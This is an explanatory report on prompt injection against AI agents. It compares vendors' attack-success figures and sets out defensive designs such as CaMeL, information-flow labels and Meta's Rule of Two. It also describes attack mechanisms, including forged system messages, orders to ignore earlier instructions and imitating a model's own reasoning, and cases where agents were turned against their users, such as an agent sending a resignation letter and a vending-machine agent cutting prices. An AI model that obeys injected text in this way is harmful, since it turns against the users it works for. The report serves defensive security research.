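| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios (Anthropic) | Not specified | On | 0% |

The scores of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra come from different companies' tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one company's test and 27.0% in the other's, so the choice of attacks and the set-up can shift a result by several points. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on. The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is sounder because Anthropic gave both the same attacks, though Anthropic chose the test.

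Even among one company's models, rankings can reverse from one test to another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan attacks but better in the browser, where attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time without safeguards. A customer choosing a browsing agent would pick a different model depending on which test's results they read.

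Two separate safeguards are behind the 0% result. One scans what Claude reads for injections, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they happen. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The Gray Swan attacks are a fixed set that contestants wrote for an earlier competition, so 15 attempts means 15 existing attacks rather than 15 rounds of adapting to the model. An attacker who studies Opus 5 specifically would probably achieve a success rate above 2.0%.

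Google's models are harder to compare with other vendors'. VentureBeat's comparison of vendors' disclosures lists only relative improvements for Google, with no attack success rates by number of attempts or with safeguards on and off. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, collects rates for Gemini from an older Gray Swan benchmark. These run as high as 75.6% within 100 attempts, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but Google has since replaced the Gemini models tested.

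Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, models gained lasting robustness only from training in which the attack kept adapting to the model. OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red in much the same way, which plausibly explains its progress. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol but 0.21% on Astra, and direct attempts to override the developer's instructions almost never work. OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, so this resistance could partly be specific to that attacker. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's human-written attacks is better evidence that the resistance extends to other attackers.

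Robustness can also decline from one release to the next. OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Independent tests with attackers who adapt are rarer and give much worse results. According to VentureBeat, Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, found that the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation. Pop-ups that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded about 92% of the time in a test that favoured the attacker. Neither result can be compared with the vendors' rates, but both involve an attacker who responds to what the model does, which a fixed list of attacks does not test.

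## Application designs that limit what an injection can do

Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's text, and build the application so that this does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, base such designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so their patterns restrict what an agent can do. Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest of these guarantees don't stop the model from confusing instructions with data.

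In the most restrictive pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions, such as fetching a customer's last order, and never sees the result. No third-party text reaches the model, so it has no injected instructions to follow. An email assistant cannot work this way because it has to read mail.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send today's schedule to Anna. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes the list of actions when it has seen only her request:

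1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to Anna's address, with the text still to be written.

Ordinary software then carries out only the steps in the plan. If a calendar invitation contains an instruction to forward Maria's inbox to a stranger, the software refuses it because the plan has no such step.

The guarantee covers the choice and order of actions but not their content. The model has to read the calendar to write the email, so text in an invitation can change what Anna receives. If Maria asks the assistant to notify her regular collaborators, the recipients also come from her mail, and an injection may alter them. A few harmless-looking tools can be enough for an attack. For example, an agent allowed only to find and move files could still put sensitive ones on a public network drive.

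In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimate how much a fixed plan stops by sorting the 144 pairs of task and attack in the banking part of AgentDojo. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the planned actions could be enough for the attacker, so about a third of the pairs need a further defence. The exception among the 97 involved a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the model wrote a program that would call whichever tool the file named, which let the attacker choose the actions again.

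A plan also lasts for only one request, so a delayed trigger like the one in the calendar-invitation attack on Gemini can still influence the next plan. To prevent this, the application has to keep untrusted text away from the planning model on later turns too.

### Two models and a labelled program

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, does this by dividing the work between two models. A privileged model sees Maria's request and can call tools, but never reads her mail. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the mail. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

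The quarantined model can still fall for an injection and return a false answer. If its job is to find an address in an email, the attacker may get it to return a different one, and the application will then send the right document to the wrong person. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a check on the values themselves. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how the parts fit together. If Maria asks the assistant to send the budget to the address in Tom's last email, CaMeL works as follows:

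1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, based on her request alone. The program fetches Tom's email, has the quarantined model extract the address, fetches the budget and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. The budget's label might list Maria and the finance team as readers.
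3. The quarantined model returns an address. If an injection has made it return the attacker's, the interpreter stores that address with a label showing that it came from an email.
4. Before the budget goes out, a policy examines the tool call, its arguments and their labels. The attacker is not a permitted reader of the budget, so the policy denies the call.

The policy stops the attack at the last step, after the injection has already fooled a model. Without the policy, the program would have sent the budget to the attacker. Data can also still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, such as whether it sends a reminder, but it cannot add a new branch.

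### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL consistently protects well against injections, but it greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). In *AgentSys* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 31% to zero and the share of tasks completed from 64% to 30%. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on, and it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks. It completed about twice as many with the policies off, but some injections succeeded.

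All three papers propose systems that compete with CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to the test, so CaMeL's own developers might get better results from it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of those developers, tested CaMeL's planning alone, without any policies. On a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

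Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. Stronger models are better at this, so the drawbacks of planning will probably keep shrinking. The drawbacks of the policies may not, because some tasks require data flows that a policy forbids. Garby and colleagues cite a similar system, TypeGuard, whose policies cut completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. Its developers observed that no secure policy would permit the data flows in many of those tasks.

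AgentDojo may also understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that agents using most of the defences it compared still completed over half of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, but that all the defended agents running on GPT-4o lost much of their usefulness on AgentDyn's more dynamic tasks.

Agents that operate a computer are harder to protect because what they can click depends on the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents, which added 1.88 times the tokens that the undefended agent used. Attacks using fake cookie notices still succeeded because the additional checks could not distinguish fake notices from real ones without also obstructing ordinary tasks.

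### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels along as data are combined, and checks them before an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a version from Microsoft. It uses one label for integrity (whether the data come from a trusted source) and another for confidentiality (who may read them).

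Combined data take the stricter label. For confidentiality, this means that only people who may read every source may read the result:

readers(summary) = readers(email 1) ∩ readers(email 2)

If Maria and Anna may read the first email, and Maria and Tom may read the second, only Maria may read a summary of both. For integrity, the whole summary is untrusted if either email is untrusted.

In FIDES, the model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and does not need a complete plan in advance. The application checks each proposed action against the labels of everything in the context. Once the context contains an outsider's email, for example, the agent may no longer email external addresses. Such restrictions would soon block most useful work, so FIDES stores untrusted results in variables outside the context. A quarantined model can then extract an answer from them in a fixed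 format, such as yes or no, that leaves no room for an instruction.

FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Practical attacks succeeded without those policies, so hiding data in variables is not enough by itself. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner on GPT-4o and 16% more on the reasoning model o1. However, choosing each step separately uses many more tokens. In computer-use tests, a FIDES-style agent added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

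### Where the guarantees end

A label protects data only where the software tracks it. Garby and colleagues describe a gap in CaMeL's tracking. If a program skips an assignment because a bank balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals something about the balance but still counts as public, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. To exploit this, an attacker would need the privileged model to write such a program without having seen the attacker's text, so the gap weakens CaMeL's guarantee but does not provide a ready method of attack.

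The boundary between two agents is a more practical weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicants' data, which contained an injection, and the coordinating agent included the summary in a written request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the injection and added an email to an outside address. The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent and zero with this change.

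Labels cannot show whether a permitted instruction is honest. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in a programming language whose information-flow guarantees they proved by computer. Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, and it completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori can declare untrusted data acceptable for a particular use. Removing that ability blocked the attack but also prevented the agent from paying a genuine bill from a file. Maria's assistant would face the same problem if she told it to follow the instructions in Anna's last email.

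*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what several designs protect. Dongol compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also learn from the reference agent. Suppose Maria lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. By this standard, an injection that obtains a password reset code causes a leak, but one that obtains her calendar does not, because an ordinary meeting request would also have obtained it.

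One of the proofs shows that an application is secure, whatever the plan, if it permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. This holds if each injection amounts to a single tool call and the attacker sees only the content and order of messages. If the application instead waits until just before the agent opens a private file, an injection can already have sent out whatever was in the agent's memory.

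This protection would prevent Maria's assistant from answering an email after reading it. The proofs don't measure this loss of function, so an application that refused every call would still count as secure. They cover only leaks, so they don't rule out an injection that deletes her mail. They also don't apply to agents whose model chooses every action as it goes.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Few developers will want to write a policy for every tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, based partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

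- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions like deleting files.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like Maria's. With A removed, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. This blocks attacks from strangers, but the Morris II worm arrived in replies from people the victim already knew. With B removed, the assistant has no access to her mailbox and is useful mainly for testing. With C removed, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting recipients prevents theft by outsiders, but as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues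 note about internal mail, an injection could still make the assistant ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol's result on late withdrawal adds the condition that the agent must hold nothing private while it browses, including memories from earlier sessions. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences and does not claim it prevents lesser ones, such as false information in a summary.

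### Permissions, allowlists and sandboxes

Narrow permissions reduce the harm from both injections and ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent has access to the payment system and the amount is within its limit, but renewing the contract is not part of its task. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to a particular task and resource, with a new grant for anything sensitive. If Maria asked only for a summary, her assistant would get a credential that can read mail but not send it.

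An allowlist limits the sites to which an application can send data, but it can go out of date. Brodt and colleagues include an example in their dataset, the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. An approved domain had expired, and an attacker could buy it for $5 and receive customer records there. Whoever maintains the list has to check who owns each domain and, because of attacks like EchoLeak, whether its services forward requests elsewhere.

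A sandbox runs the agent's code in an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. It can limit the damage from malicious code, but it does not check the content of permitted traffic. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, an injection can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL therefore complements a sandbox by checking each tool call.

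Several vendors use simpler measures like these in their products, such as confirmations in Gemini, limits on which addresses ChatGPT may open, and default approvals in Anthropic's Chrome extension.

### Approval by a person

How much an approval protects the user depends on what it covers. Dongol models an assistant that reads an email, gets the user's approval for a reply and then sends it. If the approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message, an injection can use that approval first to send private data, and the application then blocks the user's own reply. If the approval covers the exact message, the injection can send only what the user has already accepted. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little from when the reply arrives.

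Approval also works only if people read what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to be little burden on a desktop, where a user who has asked for an email is willing to look at it, but more difficult with a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop examining them. An application can ask less often if its labels already show that an action is safe.

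Brodt and colleagues also recommend requiring the user's confirmation before an application writes to its long-term memory. This is probably worth the user's attention, because memory writes are rarer than tool calls and confirmation would have given the victims of ZombAI and ZombieAgent a chance to refuse the planted instruction.

### Measures by stage and cost

Brodt and colleagues classify these and other measures by the attack stage they address and rate them on three kinds of drawback. The table leaves out filters and model training.

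| Measure | Stage it addresses | Loss of usefulness | Effort to build | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Initial access | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separate handling of instructions and data, as in CaMeL | Initial access | High | High | Medium |
| User confirmation | Persistence in memory, final action | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Frequent resets of the running system | Persistence | High | High | Low |
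| Detection of text that copies itself | Spread to other devices | Low | Low | High |
| Only the tools each step needs | Spread on one device | Medium | High | Medium |
| Isolation of sensitive data from the model | Spread on one device | Low | Medium | High |
| Check that an action fits the authorised aim | Final action | Low | Medium | Low |
| Programmable policies | Final action | Low to high | Medium | Medium |
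| Sandbox | Final action | High | High | Low |
| Marker strings planted in private data | Final action (detects access afterwards) | Low | Low | Low |

They found no measure against reconnaissance and concluded that strong prevention always reduces usability. Their ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the tests of CaMeL support the high rating for separating instructions from data.

The stage given for the table's first two rows is questionable because neither design prevents initial access. A fixed plan does not keep the attacker's text out of the context window, and in CaMeL the text still reaches the quarantined model. Both designs act later, by restricting which tools the application calls or what data it passes to them. A developer who relied on the table might therefore think that a fixed plan reduces the need for checks on the final action, but only those checks can catch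 the altered emails and payments that such a plan allows.

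## Why new techniques arrive before defences catch up

A vendor can only repair a flaw that someone has found, so attacks trivially come before defences. The stronger claim is that attackers keep finding techniques that work after vendors have trained and patched against the known ones. Several causes could explain this lag, some with much better evidence than others.

### One weakness, many constructions

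Damianakis and Psounis start from the number of texts an attacker could write. If a model's vocabulary V has about 100,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 50 tokens is

|V|^50 = (10⁵)^50 = 10^250

No filter can list every possible input string, and no tester can try them all. But attackers have fewer useful options than this suggests, because nearly all of these strings are gibberish.

The useful attacks are much more structured. Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text could change whether the model complies. They describe the model's handling of an instruction as six decisions: how to read the text, which source to attribute it to, how to rank it against other instructions, how to weigh the reasons for complying, how to judge the request within a situation, and what form the response should take. This is a simplified account of the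 model's behaviour, not of the network's computations. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, so the attacker has six mechanisms to use.

Researchers collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and labelled 8,663 templates by mechanism. Of the templates, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from the LLMail-Inject contest, whose participants faced working defences.

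| What the attacker changes | Example | Benchmark templates | Contest templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | An order to disregard earlier orders | 99% | 99% |
| Its apparent source | Formatting that imitates a system message | 35% | 76% |
| Its legibility | Rewording, translation or encoding | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | A claim of authority or urgency | 29% | 67% |
| The situation | A game or a fictional role | 14% | 4% |
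| The form of the response | A fixed format with no room to refuse | 8% | 12% |

Many attacks combine mechanisms, though 77% of the benchmark templates use only one or two. Damianakis and Psounis sorted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications into their six mechanisms and found none that required a seventh. This supports their scheme, although they did the sorting themselves.

These attacks are hard to block even though they rely on only six mechanisms. An instruction can be reworded endlessly, so a filter that has learned a hundred versions may miss the next one. All six mechanisms exploit the model's poor separation of instructions from data, but a defence against forged system messages doesn't stop a polite appeal to urgency.

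*Beyond guardrails*, from the software company Red Hat, adds a reason why filters in particular fall behind. A filter is usually a smaller model than the one it protects, so an attacker can write a puzzle that only the larger model can solve. A filter as capable as the main model would close this gap but make every request slower and more expensive.

### What benchmarks leave out

The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the six mechanisms. AgentDojo, for example, has no template that places the request in a fictional situation.

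Judging by the contest column, attackers seem to turn to what the benchmarks neglect, but one benchmark, ASB, skews the averages. It supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates and contains almost no altered text or social pressure. Without it, the share of benchmark templates that give a reason to comply rises from 29% to about 52%, so much of that difference reflects one dataset. The share that alter the text's legibility rises only from 5% to about 9%, still far below the contest's 69%. Damianakis and Psounis caution that the contrast rests on a single contest, which was also entirely about email.

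They recommend that benchmarks include several templates for each mechanism and attacks written against a live defence. They also suggest that testers search mechanism by mechanism instead of varying known attacks at random. This would at least show a developer which kinds of attack nobody has tried, but no one has yet shown that it finds more flaws.

Benchmarks also go out of date, because a fixed set soon contains old attacks on models that few people still use. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues therefore plan to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In the first edition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

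Successes in the contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks. This is weaker evidence than it appears for an endless supply of new techniques, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and nobody patched the models during the contest. A contestant could therefore change one word of a working attack and score again.

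The organisers found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families, so one discovery can expose many products. Other strategies were more specific, and 95 attacks that succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen worked on none of the closed models.

Most scenarios also required the agent's reply to show no sign of the attack. Outside a contest, such concealment would delay defences further, because a user who sees a normal answer has nothing to report to the vendor.

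### New features and narrow fixes

Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on products and systems from 2024 to 2026. Every one used a direct instruction, and none needed more than three of the six mechanisms. Many depended mainly on how the text got in or how the data got out, such as through a hidden comment or an image that loaded automatically. New product features therefore seem to contribute more to new attacks than new wording does.

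Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depends heavily on the setting, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had worked by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. This is consistent with newer inputs being less hardened, but a graphical interface may simply be harder to defend than a coding environment.

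Some fixes block only one attack route. ZombieAgent got around the repair for ShadowLeak, and GitHub Copilot received a second CVE after its first. These cases don't show how common narrow fixes are, because researchers have little reason to publish accounts of repairs that held.

### Models that search for attacks

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that targets the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the reasoning and actions the agent would have produced. The attacker then revises the draft, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version.

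In one demonstration, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter. OpenAI also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. It trained a new version of the agent against one such class of attacks and released it to all users in December 2025, about two months after Atlas launched.

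Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training of OpenAI's later attacker. Attacker and defenders learn together, in rounds like this:

1. The training software picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as getting private data out.
2. GPT-Red may edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It tries drafts on the defender and submits one.
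3. The software rejects any attack that breaks these limits. Otherwise, the defender carries on with its task, with the attacker's text in its context.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.

The attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when it trained against a single defender, but a varied group of defenders forced it to look for weaknesses specific to each model. Early in training, it wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later, it imitated the defender's written reasoning, and the defender treated the text as its own. This is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

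The search also worked on a live system. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but outsiders may not need it. In OpenAI's copy of the public contest, GPT-5.5 without this training roughly matched human contestants when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test drafts on the target. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. Damianakis and Psounis report that a search guided by their six mechanisms often succeeded against newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, but they call the results preliminary and give no figures.

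In smaller, controlled training runs by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The defender's resistance on separate tests rose almost steadily over the same runs, which shows that the narrow fixes added up to broader protection.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt reaches a probability q of at least one success after

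k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. With a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about a 63% chance, and about 230 attempts give 90%. With a rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 2,300 attempts for the same 90%. A defence that cuts the success rate tenfold therefore makes the attacker try ten times as often. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt costs money or risks detection, and a minor one if a script can test drafts on a private account.

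Real attempts are rarely independent. Azulay and colleagues measured a single-attempt success rate of 15.1% for their visual cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.151)^5, or 56%, of the time. The measured rate was 40.9%, even though each attempt used a different assignment of symbols to words.

Unequal difficulty is enough to explain a gap like this. Suppose each request i has its own success rate pᵢ, and p̄ is the average over n requests. Even if attempts on the same request are independent,

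(1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

with equality only if all the requests are equally hard (for k above 1). If half the requests never worked and the other half each worked 30.2% of the time, the average would still be 15.1%, but five attempts would succeed on only about 42% of requests. That is close to the measured rate, though the real requests need not divide so neatly.

Other published rates show the same pattern. The table adds Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, which The Decoder reported, and Anthropic's results for two later models, quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

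| Model and attack | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, visual cipher | 15.1% | 5 | 56% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.2, visual cipher | 3.8% | 5 | 18% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, visual cipher | 8.2% | 5 | 35% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, injections | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
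| Claude Opus 4.8, injections | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, injections | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The prediction was too high in every case, most obviously after many attempts, when only the hardest cases remain. Failure within a hundred attempts is less certain than a defender might infer from the 4.7% rate, but 63% is still far too high for an assistant with access to private mail.

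Attackers can succeed more often when they learn from failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues tested this with direct injections, giving an attacking model the same number of queries either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it saw earlier results. The sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. By contrast, AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that successful automated jailbreaks of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, usually worked within the first one or two revisions, and that further revisions added little. The tasks and attackers differ too much to say which pattern is more typical.

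If an attacker sends the same email to 100,000 users of one assistant and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an average of 1,000 attempts will succeed, whether or not they are independent. Correlation between attempts makes the total more variable, since the email might work on nearly everyone or on nobody.

A long run of failed attacks does not prove that a system is secure. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant running Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to obtain its secrets. If those attempts were a fair, independent sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.05% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 2,000 more attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison concludes that vendors' training has made such attacks much harder, but still advises against deployment where an injection could do irreversible damage.

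### Whether vendors ship too early

A company that releases an agent first can win customers, while its users suffer much of the harm from an attack. This is a plausible cause of the lag, but the evidence is indirect. In October 2025, the month Atlas launched, users were already posting successful injections on social media, according to Fortune (2025). One used hidden actions in a page's buttons to copy text to the clipboard. OpenAI writes that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

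The order of events doesn't reveal a motive. OpenAI says it worked on defences long before the launch, and Atlas came with a logged-out mode and a mode that requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites. Even a careful vendor might have missed attacks that thousands of users found at once. Delaying a launch also has diminishing returns, because testers inside a company can't reproduce every page the agent will visit.

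David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches passed before better defaults made the attack rare. David C fears a similar wave if developers build LLMs into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

### Where defences have caught up

Many older techniques now work less often on at least some models. FigStep, for example, rarely works on GPT-5.2 but still often works on Claude Haiku 4.5. AI4I tested encodings, ciphers, split requests and role-play templates in roughly 50,000 attempts on each of its two models, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the jailbreaks that worked came from attacks that an attacking model rewrote in response to refusals.

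Automation also helps defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that attacks imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6. Unlike outsiders, vendors can read the model's full reasoning and know their own safeguards, and they can use far more computing power to search for attacks. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest runs of that kind.

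It is less clear how far this protection extends to unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 fell below 4% in its copy of the contest, without any safeguards outside the model. In tests using attacks and tasks deliberately left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, though grading errors account for some of the failures. It also resisted every human-written attack in the dataset from Dziemian and colleagues' contest.

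In Anthropic's test, which used its own selection of Gray Swan attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the training against GPT-Red made almost no visible difference there. The rate later fell for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own selection, which suggests that the method eventually helps against human attacks. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and note that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. GPT models are most likely to be unprepared for new techniques in those areas.

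Defences therefore lag behind techniques that nobody has yet trained against, but a vendor can close the gap within months of learning about one. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, the company's best model from four months before GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times as often as Sol did.

### Unsolvable or containable

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. David C had reached much the same view for the NCSC two weeks earlier. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers, but based this on a 0% result from a fixed set of scenarios. That result doesn't refute a prediction about attacks not yet invented.

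OpenAI and the NCSC draw different conclusions from similar premises. OpenAI relies mainly on finding attacks before criminals do, retraining the model and strengthening the surrounding safeguards. It argues that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The NCSC's David C puts deterministic safeguards first, and favours limiting what the system can do over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Red Hat takes a similar view, comparing model filters to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks on websites but can't replace a secure application.

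Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying what is guaranteed. Nobody can currently guarantee that a model will ignore every injected instruction, but a developer can guarantee that an application never sends data to an unapproved address, even if the model outputs a request to do so. This rule works equally well whether the injection uses invisible characters, an altered font or a sign in a photograph, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate the technique. CaMeL extends the idea to whole programs, but the protected system completes considerably fewer tasks.

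David C cites a simple version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. After reading a stranger's email, Maria's assistant could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search her mailbox or write in her name. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak however the attack was worded, provided the developer applied it to every action, including loading images.

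It would also stop a browser agent from using Maria's accounts after reading almost any public page, which is much of what such agents are for. OpenAI instead advises Atlas users to stay logged out where possible, give narrow instructions and check confirmation requests carefully. This limits the damage in the same way as a restrictive design, but only when users follow the advice.
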